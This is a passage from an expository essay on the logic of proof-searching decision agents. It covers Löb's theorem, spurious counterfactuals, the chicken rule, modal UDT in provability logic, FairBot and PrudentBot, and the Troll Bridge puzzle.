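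*Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong. The universe returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10 by default. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though taking the 10 would yield more.

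The argument depends on Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. The theorem is that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S. Although everything PA proves is true, PA cannot establish its own soundness, so it does not prove "if S is provable, then S" for every S.

Let S be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
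2. Then the agent's search, if it is long enough, finds a proof of S.
3. According to S, taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10. The agent's code tells it to take the 5 when it finds such a proof, so A() = 5.
4. The universe returns what the agent takes, so U() = 5. This makes the first half of S true.
5. Since A() = 5, it is false that A() = 10. A conditional with a false "if" is true, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true. This is the second half of S.
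6. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on what the two programs do, so PA can carry out the same reasoning. PA proves "if S is provable, then S".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is valid and S is true. "Taking the 10 yields 0" is a spurious counterfactual, a provable conditional that holds only because the agent doesn't take the action. More thought would not help the agent, because it has made no logical mistake. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same argument about that case.

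This agent treats its two actions differently, taking the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 otherwise. Benson-Tilsen examines an agent that treats its actions alike. It searches for a provable utility for each action, keeps the first one it finds for that action, and takes the action with the highest utility. The Löbian argument then needs an extra premise, that the agent would find "taking the 10 yields 0" before "taking the 10 yields 10". Without a premise about search order, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would contradict itself. Such an agent is at risk if it knows enough about the order of its proof search.

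Searching through short proofs first isn't a reliable way to find the honest proof, even though that proof is very short in the five-and-ten problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows why. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. An honest proof has to cover the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out and stay about the same length, so the spurious proof may now be the shorter of the two. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the spurious proof might lead the agent to the correct choice.

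Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, also describes an agent that checks every line of a proof it receives from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that an action is best, the agent takes that action. The supplier looks for a proof that taking the 5 dollars is best. Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists, because the agent would act on it and so make its conclusion true. The agent can therefore lose 5 dollars despite checking the proof.

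### The oracle and the chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a repair based on an idea that Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. It has two parts. One is a provability oracle, which says correctly whether a sentence has a proof in the chosen system. This removes the length limit. A halting oracle, which says whether any given program will ever stop, can do the job if the agent asks it about a program that searches for the proof. The other part, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov, is a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent now works as follows:

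1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does for some a, take that action immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares it to the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it halts. In that proof, a program runs the supposed predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Similarly, the agent responds to any proof that it won't take an action by taking that action, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof and the rule is never triggered.

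Slepnev derives the choice in Newcomb's problem from two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

If A() = 1, the first line of U puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box and the second line returns that amount. If A() = 2, the first line leaves the box empty and the second returns 0 + 1,000. The proof relies only on the fact that both calls to A return the same answer, not on the code of A, so the only fact about the oracle needed in PA is that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

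**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Then, by Lemma 1, PA would prove that if A() = 1, U() is both 42 and 1,000,000, so it would prove A() ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that PA has proved it doesn't take, which contradicts the soundness of PA. The same reasoning works for two boxes.

So in step 2 the agent finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. In step 3 it takes one box, and the universe returns 1,000,000.

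The short argument for Lemma 2 shows that A() = 1, but it assumes that PA is sound. People can make that assumption, and a stronger system such as standard set theory can prove it, but PA cannot, so PA cannot use the argument to prove that A() = 1. If PA could prove that, it could also prove that A() ≠ 2, which would set off the chicken rule. The agent makes the right choice partly because its own proof system is too weak to prove what it will choose.

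Slepnev originally wrote that a violation would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Commenters on the post worked out when it is enough to assume consistency, which is weaker than soundness. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the first action on its list. The agent's code then makes it take that action, and PA can verify this, so PA proves both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't. For the second action, PA would first have to prove that the rule hadn't already applied to the first, which it cannot do without assuming its own consistency.

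The chicken rule also blocks the Löbian argument in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose S is provable, so that PA proves that taking the 10 yields 0. PA also proves that taking the 10 yields 10, and therefore that the agent doesn't take the 10. Without the chicken rule, the agent would then take the 5, which makes S true. With the rule, the agent can end up taking the 10, which would make S false. Step 3 of the earlier list therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove S.

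With n actions and m candidate utilities, the agent asks n questions for the chicken rule and at most n × m afterwards. In Newcomb's problem with the four payoffs from the usual table, that is 2 + 8 = 10. The eight questions about utilities have these answers:

| Candidate utility | Provable for one box? | Provable for both boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001,000 | no | no |
| 1,000,000 | yes | no |
| 1,000 | no | yes |
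| 0 | no | no |

With the same four utilities, an agent choosing among the 1,024 policies for two actions and ten observations would need up to 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 answers. Each "no" rules out infinitely many possible proofs, so the number of queries understates the oracle's work.

### Asking about the best outcomes first

Some versions omit step 1 and get its effect from the order of the questions. Benson-Tilsen analyses one such agent, which keeps the first provable utility it finds for each action. If PA proves that an action has a utility other than its true one, PA also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. Every utility is then provable for that action, and the agent keeps the first one it asks about. So for each action, the agent ends up with either the true utility or the first one on its list.

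In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the five-dollar bill yields 5 dollars, and first looks for a proof that taking the ten-dollar bill yields 0. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would assign 0 to the ten and 5 to the five, so it would take the five and not the ten. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent gets 5 dollars instead of 10.

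This argument fails if the agent starts by asking about the highest possible utility for every action. An action that the agent provably doesn't take would then appear to give that utility, so the agent would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, playing chicken first is the only order of questions that guarantees the best available result in every universe of the kind considered. The proof covers only agents that have an oracle and reason purely by deduction, so it doesn't show that every good decision procedure must play chicken.

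*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses this order in a simpler algorithm. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent checks whether cooperating provably yields 3, then whether defecting yields 3, then whether cooperating yields 2. The third check succeeds, so the agent cooperates.

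This algorithm may still find spurious proofs, but they are harmless. Suppose it checks the ten-dollar bill before the five. It proves that taking the 10 yields 10, so it takes the 10. PA can prove that the agent does this, and therefore that it doesn't take the 5. From that, PA can also prove that taking the 5 yields 10, but the agent still gets 10. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev writes these agents in provability logic. A comment on it accurately states the guarantee that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

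The guarantee holds only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask the algorithm to advise a program that always outputs "Low". Outputting "High" would yield 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA easily proves that the program doesn't output "Med", and therefore that if it outputs "Med", it gets 3. If the algorithm considers "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med". The guarantee doesn't cover this program's actions because the program doesn't play chicken.

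### Finding copies without being told where they are

A functional agent needs a graph showing everything that depends on its algorithm. A proof-searching agent doesn't, and this is the main advantage of the approach. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, illustrates it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a separate program, A2, that computes the same output as A but may look nothing like it:

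opaque box = 1,000,000 if A2() = 1, and otherwise 0

U() = opaque box if A() = 1, and otherwise opaque box + 1,000

A simpler algorithm would replace each visible call to A with a candidate action, run the program, and compare the results. This works in the original version, but here the substitution changes only the second line. Taking both boxes then yields 1,000 more than taking one, whatever A2 returns, so the agent takes both, as a causal agent would.

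A proof-searching agent can use the fact that A() = A2() if PA can prove it. Assuming A() = 1, the agent can then prove that A2() = 1, the box is full, and U() = 1,000,000. It doesn't have to identify the predictor beforehand, or even find itself in the program, since a proof about U uses whatever connections are relevant. Nesov recommends removing even an explicit input marked "the agent's action" from a problem's description, because a solver who sees it is more likely to overlook the other places where the action matters.

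Searching for proofs answers the question of how the agent locates itself, as long as the connection is provable. Slepnev had a good solution for a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs, but none for other cases. Predictors that make random mistakes are also difficult, because the agent can't prove what the outcome will be. A programmer can get around this by having U return an expected utility, but then the programmer has to supply the probabilities in U.

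### When there is no answer to find

No computer program can implement the oracle. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical way to find it. Wentworth, who requires everything to be computable, would not accept it. Nesov describes a finite version in which the agent plays chicken only against proofs up to a certain length, but its designer must know roughly how long the genuine proofs are.

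Even with an oracle, step 2 can fail. PA may prove no utility for some action, perhaps because the payoff depends on another agent that is itself searching for proofs. Slepnev's instruction for this case is to "break down and cry". One reader proposed counting such actions as worth 0 and choosing the best of the rest, if any of those has positive utility. Slepnev agreed that this would run but was reluctant to call the result optimal. A table, by contrast, has an entry for every action, and worst-case rules can use a bound when the exact payoff is unknown.

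Bounds also help when utilities are real numbers. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that step 3 assumes the agent can tell which of two utilities is larger. This is easy with whole numbers or fractions. But two real numbers may agree in every digit checked so far, and no finite amount of checking shows that they are equal. A halting oracle could settle this for numbers that ordinary programs compute. But U calls A, which calls the oracle, and a halting oracle cannot answer every question about programs that call it.

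The post suggests looking for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is a fraction, and taking the action with the highest bound found within a time limit. The bound for the chosen action is always correct if the system is sound. In Newcomb's problem, once the agent proves that one box yields at least 1,000,000, it must end up with at least that much, and it can do so only by taking one box. The method doesn't need the chicken rule, but it brings back an arbitrary time limit, which may run out before the agent finds a good bound for the best action. A commenter proposed finding upper and lower bounds for each action and waiting until the ranges no longer overlap. This removes the time limit, but spurious proofs become dangerous again, so the agent needs the chicken rule. The agent also waits forever if two actions yield exactly the same amount.

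Benson-Tilsen has further doubts about the chicken rule. The rule works by undermining the agent's knowledge of its own behaviour, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. It also carries over poorly to agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. The obvious counterpart is to take any action with probability zero, but in one existing framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

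### Where the agent takes the other action

The chicken rule ensures that PA never rules out an action. Another objection concerns what PA can then prove about an action the agent doesn't take.

A model of PA is any structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers form one, called the standard model. There are also nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model. So when PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000, U() = 1,000 in every model where A() = 2. The agent takes one box, so A() = 2 is false in the standard model. But PA doesn't prove A() ≠ 2, so A() = 2 is true in some nonstandard models. These models serve as the possible worlds where the agent takes both boxes.

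The agent has the same code in those models, so it could take both boxes only in step 1 or step 3. It can't do so in step 3, where it compares utilities, because PA proves the right utilities, which favour one box, and any additional utilities would already have set off the chicken rule. It must therefore do so in step 1, which means that "PA proves A() ≠ 2" is true in every model where the agent takes both boxes. In these models, one of the extra numbers codes for something that satisfies the formal definition of a proof, although nobody could write it down as an actual proof. The agent therefore evaluates the action it doesn't take by looking at models in which the chicken rule has fired.

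This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. Trouble arises when the payoff also depends on what is provable. Suppose action 2 always yields 5, and action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and 10 otherwise. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10, because PA is sound and so doesn't prove that the agent does otherwise. The proof-searching agent takes action 2, for reasons that again involve Löb's theorem. Let C be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1".

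1. Suppose PA proves C. It then also proves A() = 1 → U() = 0, because 0 is the payoff in that case.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. It does so either by the chicken rule or by comparing utilities.
3. If it does so by the chicken rule, then PA proves A() ≠ 1, as C requires.
4. It cannot do so by comparing utilities. If the chicken rule hasn't fired, PA proves only one utility for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent would take action 2.
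5. So if C is provable, C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent settles for 5.

This resembles the case of the agent that never took the $100 because only a cosmic ray could have made it do so. Here the chicken rule replaces the cosmic ray, and the universe's penalty replaces the hospital bill.

A defender can point out that a universe can be rigged against any agent, for example by paying it only if it does something other than what its code makes it do. But in that universe the agent would lose whichever action its code selected, whereas here action 1 really would pay 10. The proof also fails if the agent uses a stronger system than the one U refers to, although someone could write a new universe that refers to the stronger system. The agent also gets no warning, because its formal system proves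 exactly one utility for each action, and the highest is for action 2. The choice is therefore optimal by Slepnev's standard, which is that the agent takes whichever action its formal system proves to be best.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the same point with a universe in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. This resembles Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that can cross a bridge safely only if its reasoning is consistent. The post argues that a sentence about the world can provably follow from a sentence about the agent's action without being a real consequence of the action, and that in this case intuition is a better guide than the proof.

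## The same agents in provability logic

Most steps in an argument about a proof-searching agent concern what is provable, including what is provable about provability. Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) expresses those steps without source code, numbers or proof lengths. A reader can then work out what an agent does by filling in a small table.

GL is ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol. A box in front of a sentence means "PA proves that", so □P means that P is provable. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a sentence that is trivially true. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the principles that govern the box:

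- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
- □(□P → P) → □P. This is Löb's theorem, written as an axiom.
- If GL proves P, it also proves □P.

In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that these principles are complete. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic that has the formula's shape. A program can decide what GL proves, even though no program can decide in general what PA proves.

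An agent that acts on proofs about its own action has a circular definition, because its action depends on what is provable about that action. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, shows when such a definition has a solution. If p appears only inside boxes in a formula F(p), then there is a formula B, which doesn't contain p, such that GL proves B ↔ F(B). Any two such solutions are provably equivalent.

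For example, p ↔ ¬□p defines a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable. Its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Without the boxes, an equivalence can have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or be solved by every sentence, like p ↔ p.

### A chain of worlds

Formulas without variables have a simple interpretation on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each world, and □P is true at a world when P is true at every earlier world. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every formula of the form □P is true there, even □⊥.

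| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true |

PA proves a formula of this kind if the formula is true at every world. The formula is true of the ordinary whole numbers if it is true at every world from some point on. The last row of the table therefore expresses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The statement that PA is consistent is true, but PA doesn't prove it, because it is false at world 0. The numbered worlds stand in for the nonstandard models of PA.

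The proof of Löb's theorem becomes an ordinary induction. Suppose that □P → P is true at every world. At world 0, □P is true because there are no earlier worlds, so P is true. At world 1, P is true at every earlier world, so □P is true, and so is P. The same step works at every later world, so P is true everywhere and PA proves it.

Every row of such a table eventually stops changing. By a normal form theorem discussed in *On GL* (Boolos, 2010), any formula without variables is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, and each of these changes its truth value at most once. If a formula has boxes nested at most d deep, its row stops changing by world d.

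### The universe runs the agent, and the agent reasons about the universe

A comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* defines decision theories and decision problems in GL. A modal decision theory has one formula for each action, giving the conditions under which the agent takes it. Actions and outcomes can appear in these formulas only inside boxes. A modal decision problem has one formula for each outcome, and in these the agent's action can also appear outside boxes. Exactly one of the theory's formulas must be true, and exactly one of the problem's.

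The difference comes from what each program can do. The universe program can call the agent and use whatever it returns, which corresponds to an action outside a box. The agent can't run the universe in the same way, because the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe again, and neither would finish. So the agent has to prove things about the universe instead.

This restriction also guarantees that the agent has a definite action. After substituting the problem's formulas for the outcomes in the theory's formulas, every mention of an action is still inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one solution for any pairing of a theory with a problem.

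### The smallest agent

The simplest useful agent either acts or doesn't, and wants a single outcome. Let A mean that the agent acts and U that it gets the outcome. The agent acts exactly when it is provable that acting would lead to the outcome:

A ↔ □(A → U)

Suppose first that the outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts, so that U ↔ A. Then A → U is equivalent to A → A, which is true at every world. So □(A → U) is also true at every world, and so are A and U.

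Now suppose that the outcome occurs exactly when the agent doesn't act, so that U ↔ ¬A.

1. At world 0 every box is true, so the agent acts and U is false.
2. At world 1 the agent acts only if A → U was true at world 0. It wasn't, so the agent doesn't act, and U is true.
3. At every later world, the failure at world 0 still makes the box false. The agent doesn't act, and U is true.

The agent's action is therefore equivalent to □⊥, which is false in the standard model of arithmetic. So the agent doesn't act, and it gets the outcome.

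If U is always false, the agent acts at world 0 and nowhere else, as before, but nothing it does can bring U about. If U is always true, the agent acts and gets U. When U depends only on whether the agent acts, and not on what is provable, there are just these four cases:

| Rule for U | Agent acts | U is true |
|---|---|---|
| U ↔ A | at every world | at every world |
| U ↔ ¬A | only at world 0 | from world 1 on |
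| U always false | only at world 0 | nowhere |
| U always true | at every world | at every world |

The agent gets U in every case where that is possible. In the second row, the trial at world 0 prevents the spurious implication A → U from being provable. If the agent acted at no world, A → U would be true everywhere because A was false, so it would be provable and the agent would act.

### Modal UDT

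Modal UDT extends the idea to m actions and n outcomes. For each outcome, from best to worst, and for each action in a fixed order, the agent asks:

□(action i → outcome j)?

The agent takes the first action for which the answer is yes, or a default action if every answer is no. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes the agent as collecting every provable action-outcome pair and choosing the one with the best outcome. Both procedures select the same action if they break ties the same way.

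There are m × n queries. For one yes-or-no action and one desired outcome, this makes four, and the agent's whole decision rule fits on one line:

A ↔ □(A → U) ∨ (□(A → ¬U) ∧ ¬□(¬A → U))

The agent acts if acting provably secures U. It also acts if acting provably fails to secure U and not acting doesn't provably secure it either, because the tie-breaking order puts acting first.

Newcomb's problem has two actions and four possible payoffs, which gives eight queries. Suppose the predictor runs the agent, so taking one box always yields 1,000,000 and taking both always yields 1,000. The agent first asks whether each action yields 1,001,000, then whether each yields 1,000,000, and so on, asking about one box before both each time.

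| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query answered yes | One box yields 1,001,000 | Both yield 1,001,000 | One box yields 1,000,000 |
| Agent takes | one box | both | one box |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At world 0 every answer is yes, so the agent acts on the first query and gets less than the payoff stated in that query. The answer to that query is therefore no at every later world. At world 1, "both yield 1,001,000" is still provable because the agent has not taken both boxes at any earlier world. The agent takes both, and that implication fails too. From world 2 on, the first provable implication is the correct one, so the agent takes one box.

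An answer can change from yes to no along the chain, but not back. When the payoffs depend only on the action, the table therefore settles by world m × n at the latest, and often much sooner. A person or a program can fill it in without a halting oracle, because the whole universe has been reduced to formulas of GL, in which the only uncertain facts are about provability.

Like the earlier agents that check the best outcomes first, modal UDT doesn't need a separate chicken rule. PA can't prove a spurious implication from an action to a better outcome than the agent gets. If it did, the search would have stopped at that implication or sooner, and the agent would have received an outcome at least that good, since PA proves only truths. A spurious implication from an action to a worse outcome than the action would produce does no harm if the correct implication is also provable, because the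 search reaches the better outcome first.

This argument assumes that the correct implications are provable. It doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Evil problems

For any modal theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is a problem on which T does worse than a very simple rival. The problem contains a formula B that describes what T does on this same problem, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a B exists. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as T, and the best outcome if it takes any other action.

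T gets the second-best outcome because it takes the action that T takes. An agent that always takes a different action, without proving anything, gets the best outcome.

This may look unfair to T, but the problem satisfies a natural standard of fairness. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If a and b are the actions of two agents and P is the problem, then

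(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

The problem is provably extensional if GL proves this. A problem in which the agent's action appears only outside modal boxes always qualifies. Evil problems also qualify, because B is part of the problem, like the amount of money in the transparent box, and doesn't change when a different agent plays.

For modal UDT with two actions, the evil problem works out like this:

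| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT takes | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| Action that gets the best outcome | action 2 | action 1 | action 2 |

Modal UDT takes action 1, and an agent that always takes action 2 does better.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the counterfactual. Replacing modal UDT with the agent that always takes action 2 improves the result, so T fails by that standard. A functional agent would instead consider what would happen if its own algorithm returned action 2. In that case B would also be action 2, and the outcome would still be second-best. Any agent that takes T's action gets the second-best outcome, and T can't avoid taking its own action, so none of its possible outputs would have been better.

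### Adding an axiom

No modal theory does best on every extensional problem. But for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA strengthened with φ.

The simplest φ lists what each action leads to. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove the correct implication for the best action. It can't prove that an action it takes leads to anything better, because φ is true and the system is sound. So it takes an action with the best outcome.

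Here the axiom does assume the answer. It is a complete table of payoffs, so whoever supplies it has already solved most of the problem. The theorem shows only that modal UDT can use such a table without being misled by spurious proofs. That is still a real property, since the agent in the five-and-ten problem could prove the correct payoffs and yet take the 5.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* requires less than the whole table. Suppose a rival theory takes some action on a provably extensional problem and gets some outcome. If modal UDT's system can prove both facts, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. By extensionality, the system can prove that taking the rival's action leads to the rival's outcome. Modal UDT's search stops there unless it has already stopped at something at least as good. The system must still be able to prove how the rival does on this problem.

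Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out a further simplification, given in a comment on the post, that removes the reference to particular problems. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For any provably extensional modal problem, modal UDT does as well as possible if it uses PA+n for a large enough n. The same holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

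In the chain of worlds, a formula without variables is provable in PA+n if it is true from world n onwards, so each added axiom lets the agent ignore one more of the lowest worlds. The payoff of each action is given by a formula whose truth value stops changing after some world. Once n is past that point, PA+n proves the true payoff.

Consider again the universe in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

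| | World 0 | World 1 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of action 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Modal UDT with PA takes | action 1 | action 2 |
| Modal UDT with PA+1 takes | action 1 | action 1 |

With PA, the agent tries action 1 at world 0 and gets 0, so "Action 1 yields 10" is unprovable and the agent ends up with 5. PA+1 excludes world 0, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

The evil problem for ordinary modal UDT can be solved the same way. PA+2 proves that ordinary modal UDT takes action 1 in that problem, and modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But modal UDT with PA+2 is itself a modal theory, so it has its own evil problem, which takes a larger n to solve. No single n is therefore large enough for every problem, although a large enough n exists for each one.

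The charge of smuggling is much weaker against a consistency axiom. The axiom contains no payoffs, and the designer can choose n without solving the problem, by counting how deeply the boxes in the problem's formulas are nested. Choosing too large an n does no harm, since the stronger axioms are also true if PA is sound. The designer does supply confidence in PA, which the agent could not have derived from PA alone.

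The charge applies again outside GL. A universe program can make its payoff depend on any sentence of arithmetic, including sentences that no PA+n settles, such as the statement that all the systems PA+n taken together are consistent. If the payoff depends on that statement, the agent needs an axiom that goes beyond the whole series, and its designer has to know something about the problem to pick it.

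### Universes that predict by proof

The optimality theorems cover universes that run the agent. They don't cover universes that try to prove what it will do. In one such version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. Modal UDT then behaves as follows:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
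| Opaque box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Agent takes | one box | both | both | one box | default |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 or 1,000 |

By world 4, each action has led to more than one payoff, and the answer to all eight queries is no, so the agent takes its default action. If that is to take one box, it gets nothing, because PA doesn't prove that it takes one box. An agent that takes one box unconditionally gets 1,000,000, because PA proves that it does. These two agents take the same action and get different payoffs, so the problem isn't extensional. Consistency axioms don't help modal UDT here, because they only move the same pattern to higher worlds.

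No other modal theory avoids the difficulty altogether. Suppose the agent gets a reward in one problem if PA proves that it acts, and in another if PA proves that it doesn't. An agent that always acts wins the first, and one that never acts wins the second. But in a modal theory the problem appears only inside boxes, and at world 0 every box is true, so the agent must do the same thing there on both problems. If it acts there, PA can't prove that it doesn't act, so it loses the second problem, and by the same reasoning it loses the first if it doesn't act there.

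The result depends on how strong the predictor is. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that one modal agent can win both problems if the predictor uses PA+100. The commenter conjectures that if there are N actions and one such problem for each, a single theory can win them all exactly when the predictor uses at least PA+(N − 1).

The post studies an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system after every failed search, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones found nothing. Even a predictor with a much stronger system than any of these can fail to predict this agent. In another example, the agent gets 5, while an agent that always takes the other action gets 10. To prove that it could get 10, the agent would have to prove that the predictor's system is consistent, and its own system is too weak for that.

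Two agents that both reason by proof can also reach a good outcome. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing once. One of them, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation is therefore equivalent to □(the other cooperates). Both cooperate at world 0, therefore at world 1, and so on up the chain, so both cooperate in the actual game. The two programs don't need to be identical, or even written in the same language.

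FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which has a second condition for cooperating: PA+1 must prove that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot meets this condition and CooperateBot doesn't, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. Plain PA couldn't prove that FairBot meets it, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

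There is still no best modal agent. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also describe an infinite series of increasingly cautious versions of FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

PrudentBot's second query is about a game it isn't playing, and no agent can get the same results without asking about other games. Suppose an agent's action depends only on what PA proves about how its opponent will treat it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable too, so the agent gets the same answers about both opponents and has to treat them alike.

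## Other ways to represent what an action would bring about

Proof-searching agents treat "if I took this action" as a logical implication. The chicken rule blocks many spurious counterfactuals, but the Troll Bridge puzzle suggests the rule is not enough. The puzzle is the main reason some researchers have looked for a different way to represent what an action would bring about.

### Troll Bridge

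Sam Eisenstat discovered the mathematics behind the puzzle that Abram Demski presents as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge while the agent is crossing if Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The simplest version of the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays where it is. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

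1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it does so only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. PA then proves that crossing yields both −10 and 10, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since PA is inconsistent and the agent crosses, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
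6. So if PA proves S, then S is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the agent and the troll, so PA can carry it out too.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

PA is consistent, so it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent stays. Step 4 follows the original mathematical version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), which retells the story, objects that the agent would have to assume its own consistency to complete the argument. The steps above don't need that assumption, because they derive an inconsistency, and the troll destroys the bridge in that case.

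The result does depend on details of the agent's code, as another commenter pointed out to Demski. Modal UDT refuses to cross if it asks about crossing before it asks about staying, but it crosses safely if it asks in the opposite order. Demski replies that the troll can be changed to match the agent, since the general idea is that it destroys the bridge when the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". To stop the agent that asks about staying first, the troll only has to check whether PA+1 is inconsistent, instead of PA. On the chain of worlds, the three cases look like this:

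| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about crossing first | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| Asks about staying first | stays, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |
| Asks about staying first, troll checks PA+1 | stays, 0 | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 |

The same change stops an agent that asks about crossing first but reasons in PA+1, which could have crossed the original bridge.

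Staying is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent is certain that the bridge would collapse if it crossed, although nothing suggests that PA is inconsistent, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

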